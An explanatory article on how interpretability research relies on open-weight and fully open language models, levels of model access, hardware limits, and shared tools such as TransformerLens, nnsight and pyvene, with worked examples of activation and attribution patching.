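# How interpretability research depends on open-weight models and shared tools

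## What researchers need in order to look inside a model

Interpretability research studies what an AI model computes on the way to an answer, what the intermediate quantities represent, and which of them the answer depends on. Most current work concerns large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Their developers design the training procedure, but nobody writes the resulting computation by hand, and testing a model's answers gives only indirect evidence about that computation. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out that two models can give identical answers by very different routes, one of them a shortcut that fails when conditions change.

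To tell two such models apart, a researcher has to examine their internals, and whether that is possible depends first on who holds the weights. The weights, or parameters, are the numbers that training adjusts, and a modern model has billions of them. Anyone can download and run an *open-weight model*. Outsiders can use a *closed model* only through a product or a programming interface, and the company keeps the weights.

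### One prompt through a transformer

Nearly all of today's language models are transformers, and a short prompt can show how one works. *Week 1*, the opening lesson of a Northeastern University course on the subject, uses the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", which the model should continue with "trumpet".

The software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; say there are four. It then looks up an embedding for each token, which is a long list of numbers (a vector), and adds information about the token's place in the sentence. The list has hundreds of entries in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. The model then updates the four vectors layer by layer.

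Each layer has two parts, attention and a small network called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). Attention moves information between positions. *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes how the layer derives a query, a key and a value from each token's vector. It compares the query at "the" with the keys at that position and all earlier ones. The better a key matches, the more of its value flows into the vector at "the". Several attention heads do this in parallel, each with its own queries, keys and values. Without them, the final position would hold only the word "the", which gives no hint of a trumpet. The MLP transforms the vector at each position separately.

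Both parts add their output to the existing vector and leave the rest of it in place. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, treat this running vector, the *residual stream*, as a channel through which all the layers communicate. If $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, then, leaving out some rescaling steps,

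$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The residual stream at any depth is the sum of the embedding and everything the layers up to that point have added. Researchers can therefore separate the terms and study what each one contributed.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a matrix, $W_U$, which yields one score (a *logit*) for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. If the model predicts correctly, "trumpet" gets the highest probability. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

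The user of a language model sees only the token it outputs. Between the input and that token, the model computes *activations*, which are lists of numbers at each layer and position. Someone who runs the model on their own machine can halt the program after the embedding, at the output of a single attention head, at individual neurons inside an MLP, or in the residual stream between two layers. At any of these points, they can copy the numbers out or put different ones in. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024) observe in *NNsight and NDIF* that research on the internals of trained networks follows this one pattern, with researchers inserting their own code between the steps of the model's computation.

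### Reading, intervening and taking gradients

Reading a model's activations means copying them out while it runs. Researchers then need a way to decode the copies. A crude method, the *logit lens*, applies $W_U$ to an intermediate layer as though it were the last, which gives a series of provisional answers across the layers. For the Miles Davis prompt, the Northeastern lesson shows "thing", then "jazz", then "horn" twice, then "trumpet". *VISIT* (2023) applies the same kind of decoding to GPT-2 small, an early open-weight model, with the prompt "Buenos Aires is the capital of". At the output of block 8, with several of the model's twelve layers still to run, "Argentina" already has a probability of about 63%. Researchers also train probes, which are simple classifiers that predict some property of the text, such as a word's part of speech, from the activations alone. Sparse autoencoders,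 which also use the copied activations, are small networks that rewrite an activation as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary.

Reading is the least demanding operation. Somebody has to run the model and save the vectors, and in principle a company could do that and share the file. But a reading proves little. The Northeastern lesson discusses an experiment in which Wendler and colleagues had a model translate from French to Chinese and found that the middle layers decoded to English words. The model may translate by way of English, but there are other possible explanations. $W_U$ comes from training on mostly English text, so it may turn any vector into English more readily, or the effect could come from how the software splits words. Even if the English is there, later layers may not use it.

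To find out whether they do, one has to intervene by changing an activation, letting the remaining layers recompute, and seeing what happens to the output. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues give a small example on Llama 3.1 8B, an open-weight model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. They set three neurons in one MLP to the value 10 while the model processes "The truth is the", and the model produces "lie" instead of "truth".

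An arbitrary value like 10 may put the model in a state that no real text would cause, so researchers often take the replacement from a second prompt, a method called *activation patching*. In the trumpet example, the second prompt could be the same sentence with a cellist's name in it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes two directions of patching. Researchers can save the activations from the Davis prompt and paste them one at a time into the run with the cellist's name. If a patch brings "trumpet" back, that activation was sufficient to restore the answer. They can also paste the cellist's activations into the Davis run, where a patch that breaks the answer shows that the original activation was necessary. The two tests can give different results, for instance when two components each carry the information and either is enough to produce the answer.

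Researchers need to change a model's activations partway through a computation and run the rest of the network on the changed values, which even a complete file of saved activations does not allow. They need to do this once for every component they test, and according to *AtP* (2024), a state-of-the-art model may have billions of candidates.

Gradients offer a shortcut. A gradient gives the rate at which an output score changes as each activation changes slightly, and software obtains all the rates together in one *backward pass*, the same procedure that training relies on. Let $M$ be the score of interest, say the logit of "trumpet" minus the logit of "cello". Let $a$ be an activation and $\delta$ the change that a patch would make to it. The true effect of the patch and its estimate are

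$$\Delta = M(a+\delta) - M(a), \qquad \hat{\Delta} = \nabla_a M \cdot \delta.$$

*Attribution patching* computes $\hat{\Delta}$ instead of $\Delta$. It scores every component on a pair of prompts using two ordinary runs and one backward pass.

The attribution patching estimate is linear but the real response is curved, so the estimate can be badly off. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) traces most of the error to a term $\tfrac{1}{2}\delta^{\top}H\delta$, where $H$ holds the second derivatives of the score. The curvature that matters is in the rest of the network's response to the patch. In three model families, it was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature of the component itself, and the two were almost uncorrelated, so inspecting a component in isolation doesn't reveal that its estimate is wrong. A correction that uses additional backward passes cut the error by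 up to 82% on Llama 3.1 8B.

*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) instead carries out a small number of real patches, measures how far the estimates missed, and adjusts the remaining estimates accordingly. On Gemma-2-9B, an open-weight model from Google, this lowered the error by 17% to 26% compared with spending the same computing time on checking the largest estimates. Both repairs require extensive access to the model, because the gradient has to pass back through every later layer and the only way to check an estimate is to run the real patch. An outside researcher who could perform only one of these operations would soon be stuck.

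### What each level of openness supplies

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, describe levels of access to a model with terms from software testing. Black-box access means sending inputs and seeing outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal information, and white-box access covers weights, activations, gradients and the ability to train the model further. They also define "outside-the-box" access, which covers training data, code and documentation. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, use nearly the same scheme, but they count viewing activations as grey-box access and changing them as white-box access.

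The levels of access can be partly ranked from weaker to stronger. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that access to weights is strictly stronger than access to token probabilities, since anyone with the weights can compute the probabilities. Data and code fall outside this ranking because a developer could publish them and keep the weights private. In practice, an outsider usually faces one of four situations.

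| Level of openness | What the outsider gets | A study it permits | A study it rules out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-only interface | Replies to any prompt | Searching for prompts that draw out harmful answers | Measuring directly how close the model came to a different answer |
| Interface with token probabilities | The same, plus the probabilities of output tokens | Measuring how a change of wording shifts the odds of an answer | Patching activations to find which components an answer depends on |
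| Open weights | The parameters, and through them every activation and gradient | Activation patching, attribution patching, further training | Finding out when in training a skill appeared |
| Full openness | The same, plus training data, training code and intermediate checkpoints | Following a skill from checkpoint to checkpoint and back to the data | Direct study of the strongest models, which are closed |

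*Structured access* gives researchers more than token probabilities but less than open weights. The company keeps the weights and lets outsiders run controlled experiments on the closed model. Charnock and colleagues warn that an evaluator can use even token probabilities to work out details of a model's architecture, such as the length of its internal vectors.

Open weights allow every operation described above, but they don't show how a model developed during training. Full openness adds that record. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) investigates the order in which skills emerge, so it could use only models with public checkpoints from the middle of training: the OLMo, LLM360 and Pythia families. It sampled about 20 checkpoints per model from up to the first trillion tokens of training text.

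*Represented but misread* (2026) examines how post-training, the later stages that turn a raw text predictor into an assistant, changes the way models use what they represent. For Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3, it compares the models before and after post-training. For two OLMo models and one from the Apertus project, it follows the change stage by stage, which was possible because the developers had released a checkpoint after each stage.

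Few developers release their training data and intermediate checkpoints along with the weights. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a release that includes all the intermediate checkpoints, the tokens used to train the base model, and the pool of 9 trillion tokens from which the developers drew the main pretraining data. In *Open-Weight Models Aren't Enough* (2026), James Landay of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI calls releasing only the weights "open distribution" and says it doesn't make a model open. He argues that without the training data, nobody outside can study how that data shaped a model's cultural assumptions. His view is too harsh for much interpretability work, since researchers can patch a component without knowing what data the model was trained on, but he seems right about questions of where a behaviour came from.

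Researchers also need hardware that can run the model they download. GPT-2 can run in a web browser, where Cho and colleagues use it for teaching. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) calculates that running Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters, at its original precision takes at least 810 gigabytes of memory and eleven high-end H100 processors, which cost roughly $300,000 without servers. The largest open-weight models are now several times bigger. Stanford HAI lists Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, at 2.8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, its weights alone would fill the memory of 35 H100s.

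Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max were the most powerful open-weight models yet when Stanford HAI wrote about them in August 2026, and they had moved closer to the leading American models but had not caught up. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) finds that the leading open-weight models have consistently trailed the closed ones, and the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put the lag at less than a year. During that lag, outside researchers cannot patch activations to study a capability or failure that has appeared only in the strongest models.

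Outside researchers therefore do most of this work on open models, while the people who can study the internals of the strongest models work mainly for the companies that built them. Those companies publish some of their findings and methods, and sometimes release *artifacts*, which are trained or computed research products that others can reuse.

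## Which open models the field studies, and how heavily it relies on them

Most AI researchers agree that open weights help them, but few have counted the ways. The fullest count is in *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University. The paper examines what researchers do with open weights that they could not do through a company's interface.

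They chose eight model families from 2019 to April 2024, including GPT-2, Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Qwen, and searched for papers with a family's name in the title or abstract. They checked up to 100 of the most cited papers per family, 557 in all, and found 258 that used a model in a way that required its weights. Annotators recorded a use only when they could quote a passage that showed it, and a second or third reader reviewed unclear cases.

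In 67% of the 258 papers, researchers fine-tuned a model, or trained it further for a particular purpose. They examined a model's internals in 27% of the papers and compressed a model to run on less hardware in 27%. Some papers fall into more than one category. Less often, researchers modified a model in some other way, extended its general training, merged it with another model or used it to test hardware.

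Miller and colleagues also reviewed about 200 papers that name the closed models GPT-4 or Claude 3. In 129 of them, researchers had used the models by prompting them. A separate search found eight papers in which researchers had fine-tuned a closed model through OpenAI's interface, which reports how the training error changes but doesn't show the activations. During the CSET study, OpenAI halved the amount of data a user could upload for fine-tuning. A change like this can make a project that relies on such an interface impossible to finish.

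Of the papers that needed weights, 87% had authors from universities or other educational institutions, and 50% had authors from companies. About 35% had both. Academics publish more than companies do, which probably explains much of the difference.

These figures describe interpretability only loosely. The category of examining internals also includes work on attacks that exploit a model's gradients. The sample omits Gemma, Pythia and OLMo because Miller and colleagues selected families by downloads and benchmark results, which they acknowledge excludes models that researchers choose for their training data or checkpoints. The figure of 258 out of 557 isn't a rate of dependence either, since many of the other papers only mentioned a model. Such a rate would add little for interpretability, because outside researchers can rarely get activations from anything but an open model. It is more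 useful to count which open models they use.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues recorded the largest model in each of 184 papers on model internals cited in a 2024 survey. Of the papers since February 2023, 60.6% studied models that score below 40% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives 25%. Much better open models were available by then. The gap in size also grew, with the median newly released open model going from 2.7 times the size of the median studied model in 2019–2020 to 10.3 times in 2024.

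*The Grammar of Transformers* (2026) reviews research on syntactic knowledge in language models and counts the results by model. BERT, a 2018 Google model that fills in missing words instead of continuing a text, accounts for 30% of the results, and BERT and its variants together account for 58%. Interest in the subject grew rapidly when BERT appeared, so this subfield tends to use older models than most.

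No comparable count seems to exist for interpretability as a whole, but five papers from 2026 give a rough idea of current practice. They are *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* by McCoy, Soulos and colleagues; *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* by Hu, Niu and Varma; *Architecture, Not Scale* by Venkatesh; *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*; and *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* Qwen models appear in four of the five papers, Llama, Gemma and Pythia in three each, GPT-2 in two, and BERT in none. The papers were picked for convenience, so they cannot give reliable shares, but they do suggest that researchers have added newer model families without giving up the old ones.

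### Why researchers choose these families

GPT-2 small, a 124-million-parameter model released in 2019, remains in use partly because so many people have already studied it. The best-known result is from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), which explains how the model picks the next word after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the name that appears only once. The researchers used interventions to trace this behaviour to a *circuit*, a set of components that together carry out a task. The circuit consisted of 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which they sorted into seven classes by function.

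Researchers who develop automatic methods for finding circuits now check their results against this one, because on a new model nobody would know which components a method ought to find. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, from October 2026, still relies on GPT-2 small for three of its tasks. The circuit is an imperfect reference, since the 2022 tests of it also exposed gaps in the explanation. A method could score worse for finding something real that the original researchers missed.

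Convenience also affects which models researchers use. The online *Model Selection Guide* recommends GPT-2 small to beginners because it runs on an ordinary processor and has many tutorials. Ready-made sparse autoencoders also exist for it. The guide suggests Pythia for "serious research".

EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built the Pythia models for scientific study. It trained every size on the same text in the same order, so researchers can rule out the training text as the cause when a small and a large Pythia model differ. It also saved many checkpoints during training. But the models are weak by current standards. Hu and colleagues include them only as an "older-generation reference" and leave them out of their analysis of capability because they had no MMLU scores for Pythia.

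The same study shows why Qwen has become so common. Hu and colleagues compared 23 models from six families. They also wanted to see how size affects the results within one family, and Qwen2.5 offered six sizes between 0.5 and 32 billion parameters. They used only base models, the versions before assistant training, because that training shifts the representations.

Other researchers want to study that shift. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* investigates how models count characters, using Qwen2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models both before and after instruction tuning. All three developers publish both versions. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) uses Qwen3 for a different comparison, running the same weights with and without written-out reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B has become a standard mid-sized test case, as in the neuron-editing and attribution-patching experiments described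 earlier. Google designed Gemma 3 to run on a single graphics processor (GPU) and has published large sets of sparse autoencoders for Gemma models.

OpenAI's gpt-oss is a reasoning model whose internals outsiders can inspect. According to *Private LLM Inference on Consumer Blackwell GPUs* (2026), the 20-billion-parameter version suits consumer hardware with 16 gigabytes of memory and activates only some of its parameters for each token, which reduces computation.

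OLMo comes from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026), which compares everyday reasoning in humans and models, treats three stages of OLMo 2 as separate models: after supervised fine-tuning, after preference training, and in its final form. The study also includes GPT-4.1, a closed model, for which the researchers had to use different measures because they could not get the full logits.

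### What a full training record adds

Pythia and OLMo are *fully open models*, which are rare. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of sixteen notable open releases included the description of the training data that the Open Source Initiative requires to call an AI system open source.

The checkpoints let researchers watch a mechanism form. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, followed one of the simplest, an attention head that looks at the token just before the current one. If $A_h(i,j)$ is the share of attention that head $h$ directs from token $i$ to token $j$, the score of a head on a sentence of $n$ tokens is

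$$R_h = \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{i=2}^{n} A_h(i,\,i-1).$$

Trott measured how much each attention head in Pythia attends to the previous token, with a score of 1 for a head that always does. He used four model sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, and nine versions of each size with different random starting weights. He tested every version at 16 points in training, for a total of 576 snapshots, and ran them all on a 2022 Mac laptop.

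Such heads nearly always emerged around step 1,000 of 143,000, after roughly 2 billion tokens. A single curve fitted to all the models accounted for 95% of the variation. In the larger models the heads appeared earlier, developed faster and reached higher scores. Their location varied much more, so a claim such as "the third layer contains a previous-token head" may not hold even for the same model trained from different starting weights. Because the data and architecture were fixed, Trott could separate what depends on the starting weights from what doesn't. He measured only where the heads attend, not what the rest of the model does with the information.

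With the training data, researchers can investigate where an output came from. The survey by Barez and colleagues includes OLMoTrace, which searches an OLMo model's training text for the longest word-for-word matches with the model's output. A match shows that the phrase was in the training data, but it doesn't prove that the matching document caused the output. The search also misses anything the model learned from a paraphrase.

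*Who gets to understand AI?* (Ai2, 2026) describes a study in which Arb Research and several universities used Olmo 3's training data and intermediate checkpoints to show that reworded copies of benchmark questions in the data can make a model's progress look greater than it is. With only the weights, outsiders would have seen the higher score but could not have looked for the copies. Ai2 also mentions researchers in Texas and at Northeastern who used Olmo 3 and a search engine for very large text collections to study how models reason about drug names. Ai2 has an interest in concluding that this work required full openness, but it is hard to see how else researchers could have searched the training data.

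### What fits on one processor

Researchers often choose among open-weight models based on how much memory they need. McCoy and colleagues, whose paper appeared in August 2026, are unusually explicit about this. They took the latest release from each of several prominent open-weight families that was available on the model-sharing site Hugging Face when they ran their experiments. They then picked the largest model in each release that could run on one A100, the largest GPU they had, which gave them seven models.

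| Model | Developer | Parameters (billions) | Training data and checkpoints published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27b | Google | 27 | No |
| GPT-OSS-20b | OpenAI | 20 | No |
| Qwen3-14b | Alibaba | 14 | No |
| OLMo-2-13B | Ai2 | 13 | Yes |
| Pythia-12b | EleutherAI | 12 | Yes |
| Llama-3.1-8b | Meta | 8 | No |
| GPT-2-XL | OpenAI | 1.5 | No |

An A100 has at most 80 gigabytes of memory. At two bytes per parameter, the Gemma model's weights take up 54 gigabytes. Llama 3.1 comes in sizes of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, and the 70-billion-parameter model would need 140 gigabytes, so the smallest has to represent the family. The newest of the seven models, gpt-oss-20b, was about a year old when the paper came out. The largest of the seven has about a hundredth as many parameters as Kimi K3.

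The question in the paper was whether models encode the structure of a sentence in a systematic way. "Cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" contain the same words, so a model needs some means of tying each word to its role. McCoy and colleagues tried to approximate the model's vectors with the formula

$$E = W\Big(\sum_i f_i \otimes r_i\Big) + b,$$

where $f_i$ stands for a word, $r_i$ for its position or grammatical role, and $\otimes$ for a product that binds the two together. $W$ and $b$ stretch and shift the result to fit the model's own vector space. In all seven models, the vector at the full stop after a sentence or list was close to such a formula, and a separately trained decoder could recover the text from the approximation.

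That experiment does not show whether the models themselves use the structure. To test this, the researchers replaced a model's activations with the approximations at every layer and input token, and checked whether it still solved problems in arithmetic, logic, code and grammar. They ran this much larger test only on gpt-oss, whose behaviour remained largely the same. The stronger finding therefore rests on a single model, rather than the seven families covered by the weaker one.

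Many groups don't have hardware as powerful as an A100. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* used a GPU with 48 gigabytes of memory, and the largest model it studied has 9 billion parameters. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues put the practical limit for a well-equipped lab at about 70 billion parameters. For larger models, researchers have to split the model across many processors and adapt their experimental code to the split, unless they can use a shared service that does this for them.

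### The supply of open weights at the end of 2026

Developers in several countries still publish weights. Their models include Google's Gemma 4, Amazon's Ergo, Ai2's Olmo 3, and the small models from the French company Mistral that Hu and colleagues used. In September, Mozilla noted that a major American lab had returned to open weights over the summer, and that the US government had debated banning them but decided against it.

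The most capable open models are Chinese. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Raschka measures an open model's lag by how many days earlier a closed model had reached the same score. On December 3, 2026, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177.

Other measures give somewhat longer lags. Mozilla cites an average of about four months on a general index from the research group Epoch AI, and itself estimates 4.4 months from the length of the tasks that models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the best open-weight model for cybersecurity was GLM-5.3 from Z.ai, another Chinese developer. These figures come from different tests, models and dates, so some variation is to be expected. *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026), an essay by a Cornell professor who also works at Google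 DeepMind, warns that public benchmarks have become a very poor guide to what models can do.

For most interpretability research, limited hardware is a bigger problem than the three to seven months by which open models lag closed ones. The models that McCoy and colleagues could fit on their hardware were one to seven years old. Even if open models matched closed ones, a group with one A100 would still be studying models far less capable than the best ones.

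Who supplies the models may matter more in the long run. The Cornell essay calls open models "a lifeline for academic research", and its author asks who will pay for them. Volunteers can write open-source software in their own time, but training a large model also takes a great deal of hardware and energy. The money now comes from companies with their own commercial reasons and, he suspects, from Chinese industrial policy, though he admits outsiders can only guess how much the state contributes. Some open models may also owe part of their ability to closed ones, if their developers trained them on the closed models' outputs. Ai2, which builds open models in the US, worries that American researchers increasingly depend on models from abroad and argues for stronger domestic ones.

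If open-weight releases stopped, researchers could keep studying models they already have, such as Qwen3 and Gemma 3, but would lose the chance to study later ones. A company can make earlier results impossible to repeat by retiring a closed model, as Miller and colleagues point out, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

Licences rarely restrict this work. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* lists Qwen2 and Qwen3 under the Apache 2.0 licence and Microsoft's Phi-4 under the MIT licence. Both licences let anyone use, change and redistribute a model, including for profit, as long as they keep the legal notices. The Llama 3 and Gemma models it lists come with their developers' own terms, which add conditions on use. These conditions seldom affect someone who patches activations on a university computer. They matter more to anyone who publishes a modified model,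 because they have to pass the conditions on.

### Do small and old models skew the findings?

Trott compares interpretability to cognitive science, which for decades drew general conclusions about the mind from English speakers in rich Western countries. Interpretability researchers want to know how language models work in general, but they study the few available to them, and nobody has worked out what a representative sample of models would be. When someone finds a circuit in GPT-2, it is unclear which other models should have it.

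Some evidence suggests that the choice of model affects the results. Venkatesh looked for three kinds of circuit in Pythia and Qwen2.5. In Pythia, each attention head has its own keys and values. Qwen2.5, like many newer models, uses *grouped-query attention*, in which several heads share them to save memory. At similar model sizes, the circuits in Qwen2.5 involved far fewer components and were more stable. Within Qwen2.5, the circuit for recalling facts also shrank abruptly to a single bottleneck above a certain model size. People who know only GPT-2 and Pythia might therefore expect modern models to be harder to analyze than they are. Venkatesh attributes the difference between the families to the attention design, but they also differ in training data, among other things, so comparing just these two can't show which difference is responsible.

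In *Geometry of Decision Making in Language Models*, Joshi, Bhatt and Modi (2025) estimated how many independent dimensions the activations of 28 open-weight models occupy at each layer as the models answer multiple-choice questions. The number generally rose through the early layers, peaked and then fell. In most models, the peak came at about the point where the model settled on an answer. Llama and Pythia models showed distinct trends, so a researcher who had studied only one of these families would have found the general pattern but been wrong about some of the details.

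Hu and colleagues provide a reason to worry about weak models in particular. They measured how a word's vector moves when its context changes, and compared the pattern of movements in each model with that in Qwen2.5-32B, the strongest in their set. By one measure, similarity to Qwen2.5-32B correlated at 0.78 with a model's MMLU score but at only 0.31 with its size, which was not statistically significant. By a second measure, the correlations were 0.81 and 0.67. If that holds generally, a model that barely beats guessing on MMLU is a poor stand-in for a capable one. However, several of the models belong to the same family as Qwen2.5-32B, and their common training may account for some of the resemblance. Hu and colleagues also caution that they cannot separate capability from the quality of the training data.

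Researchers who work on small models can reply that no other models allow such thorough tests. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which form 10,296 pairs, and a researcher can patch every pair. In a large model, researchers have to estimate most effects and check only a few. Experiments on small models also take little enough compute to repeat many times. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* runs its experiments with 30 random seeds and keeps separate sets of prompts for discovery, validation and final testing. Studies of the largest models seldom have the budget for this, which makes it easy to mistake a chance result for a real one.

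Some findings from small models have also held in other models. Trott's main example is the *induction head*, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts that the same token will follow it again. Researchers have found induction heads in models of many sizes, where they sit at similar relative depths and develop in similar ways during training. Trott suggests that this is because repeating earlier sequences is so clearly useful for predicting text that almost any language model will learn to do it.

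The objection and the reply are compatible because they concern different kinds of claim. GPT-2 small is very well suited to testing whether a method recovers a known circuit, but poorly suited to showing how concentrated circuits usually are or how a model reasons through a long problem that GPT-2 can't solve. The studies by Joshi and Hu and their colleagues are better examples to follow for those broader questions, since they repeat one measurement across many model families. However, the models they sample are still much weaker than the strongest open ones, and it's unclear whether the results carry over to closed models.

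## Shared software and public platforms

Most researchers run downloaded models with Transformers, Hugging Face's free library of model code. The library is built to produce text and normally discards activations once later steps have used them, so researchers who want to save or change activations need additional software. In the early years they wrote their own for each project, but most now rely on a few shared libraries. They can also use two public services: Neuronpedia, where people can look up the features of open models in a browser, and the National Deep Inference Fabric, which runs experiments on models too large for most universities to run.

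### Patching an activation with a hook

PyTorch, the framework underneath most of this software, builds a model out of nested modules. A layer is a module that contains an attention module and an MLP module. A *hook* is a function that the researcher attaches to a module. Each time the module finishes, PyTorch gives its output to the hook before passing it on. The hook can copy the output, which gives the researcher a cached activation, or return different values, which the rest of the forward pass then uses.

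Interpretability libraries name these points and keep track of the activations at each one. In TransformerLens, one of the most widely used, `blocks.0.hook_in` is the residual stream as it enters the first layer. The library's migration guide lists the two basic commands: `run_with_cache`, which runs a prompt and returns the activations under their names, and `run_with_hooks`, which runs a prompt with the researcher's own functions attached.

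Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026), in *MURANO*, repeated part of the 2022 circuit study of GPT-2 small and the sentence about Mary and John. That study had identified three *name mover* heads, which attend to the right name and copy it to the output. To test one of them, a researcher needs a second, corrupted prompt. A simple choice is to have Mary give the drink, which changes the right answer from "Mary" to "John". In pseudocode, the patch looks like this:

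```
clean     = "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"
corrupted = "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave a drink to"
```

saved = run(corrupted).output_of(head 9.9)

function patch(output):
    output[last position] = saved[last position]
    return output

before = run(clean)
after  = run(clean, with patch hooked to head 9.9)

change = (after["Mary"]  - after["John"])
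       - (before["Mary"] - before["John"])
```

Head 9.9 is head 9 in layer 9, counting from zero. The first run saves the head's output on the corrupted prompt. The last run processes the clean prompt up to that head, replaces the head's output at the final position with the saved vector, and continues the computation from there.

Makou and colleagues used the same logit difference as their score. It averaged 3.484 on clean prompts, or odds of about 33 to 1 in favour of the right name. They then patched each of the 144 heads in turn, holding the other heads at their clean values so that the patch could not affect them. Patching the three name movers lowered the score the most, while patching two heads that the 2022 study had found to work against the right name raised it the most.

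They also tested the 2022 study's claim that a group of "S-inhibition" heads changes the name movers' queries so that the name movers attend less to the repeated name. Patching only the connection between these two groups of heads lowered the score by 28.9% of the gap between clean and corrupted prompts for head 9.9, and by 22.8% for head 10.0. For the third name mover, head 9.6, the score rose by 4.9% of the gap, so the explanation held for two of the three heads.

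Finally, they replaced the outputs of all three name movers with averages, and the score barely changed, from 3.484 to 3.520. Someone who had run only the head-by-head patches would probably have concluded that GPT-2 small depends on these heads for the answer. The most likely explanation is that backup heads, which the 2022 researchers had found, take over when the name movers are disabled.

### Rewriting a model or wrapping it

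Neel Nanda wrote TransformerLens after he left Anthropic's interpretability team and tried to do research on his own. He says in its README that he was frustrated with the free tools of the time, which could run or train models but did little to help researchers examine their internals. He modelled the library's core features on Garcon, a tool Anthropic's researchers use internally.

Until 2026, TransformerLens contained its own implementation of a transformer and converted the weights of every supported model to fit it. An experiment written for GPT-2 would also run on Llama, because the same component had the same name in both. But someone had to adapt each new architecture to the library by hand, and any departure from the original code could introduce an error. By default, the library also folded some normalization constants into neighbouring weights and centred other weights. These changes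 simplify some analyses and in principle leave the model's predictions unchanged, but the intermediate values no longer match those of the published model.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues took the opposite approach with nnsight. It leaves the original model code in place and adds the researcher's operations to it, so the activations are exactly those of the published model. It also works on any PyTorch network, including image generators. But researchers have to use whatever names the model's developers chose. For example, the list of layers is `model.transformer.h` in GPT-2 and `model.model.layers` in Llama (Dumas, 2025). Dumas's library, nnterp, is built on nnsight and gives the components uniform names without altering the computation. When it loads a model, it checks that the outputs have the right shape, that attention probabilities sum to 1, and that an intervention changes the output.

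Stanford's pyvene also wraps the original model, but researchers describe an experiment in a configuration instead of writing it as code. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) explain in *pyvene* that others can then download the configuration from Hugging Face and repeat the intervention. In one of their examples, they paste two activations into GPT-2 while it processes "The capital of Spain is": the one at "language" from "The language of Spain is" and the one at "Italy" from "The capital of Italy is". "Italian" then appears among the five most likely next words.

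In pyvene, researchers can also train an intervention's parameters. Wu and colleagues did this on Pythia 6.9B with sentences such as "Sarah walked because she". A linear probe could read the gender of the name from almost every component with 100% accuracy. The trained intervention found far fewer places where swapping the gender information would change the pronoun, so most of what the probe could read seems to have had little effect on the model's choice of pronoun.

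Speed used to matter little in choosing between these libraries. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed four of them on the same machine, and each took about a third of a second to patch a batch of 32 prompts in Llama 3.1 8B. But loading the model took about 21 seconds in TransformerLens and 6 in nnsight, probably because TransformerLens had to convert the weights first.

The differences are now much bigger for large models that many people use at once. Johnny Lin, who runs Neuronpedia, released interp-engine in August. It builds on vLLM, software that companies use to serve models to many users, and adds points where researchers can read and change activations. In *Introducing: interp-engine*, Lin (2026) reports over 40 times the throughput of Hugging Face's library on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a large Chinese model. In a demonstration that generated text while reading out activations, interp-engine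 was about 7 times faster. These are the developer's own benchmarks. interp-engine offers 34 standard hook points, whereas ordinary vLLM gives access only to the residual stream.

In April 2026, TransformerLens switched from rewriting models to wrapping their Hugging Face implementations. Version 3 uses an *adapter* to map each architecture's components onto the library's standard names. Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, calls adding new models the biggest problem of the earlier versions, since support lagged behind the field and requests piled up. Version 3 launched with 48 architectures and about 9,000 models, compared with roughly two dozen model families when version 2 came out. The README now lists more than 50 architecture families.

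This means researchers mostly no longer have to choose between uniform names and exact numbers, although somebody still has to write an adapter for each architecture. Upgrading can also change the results of an old analysis that depends on folded and centred weights, because version 3 no longer processes the weights this way unless the user asks for it.

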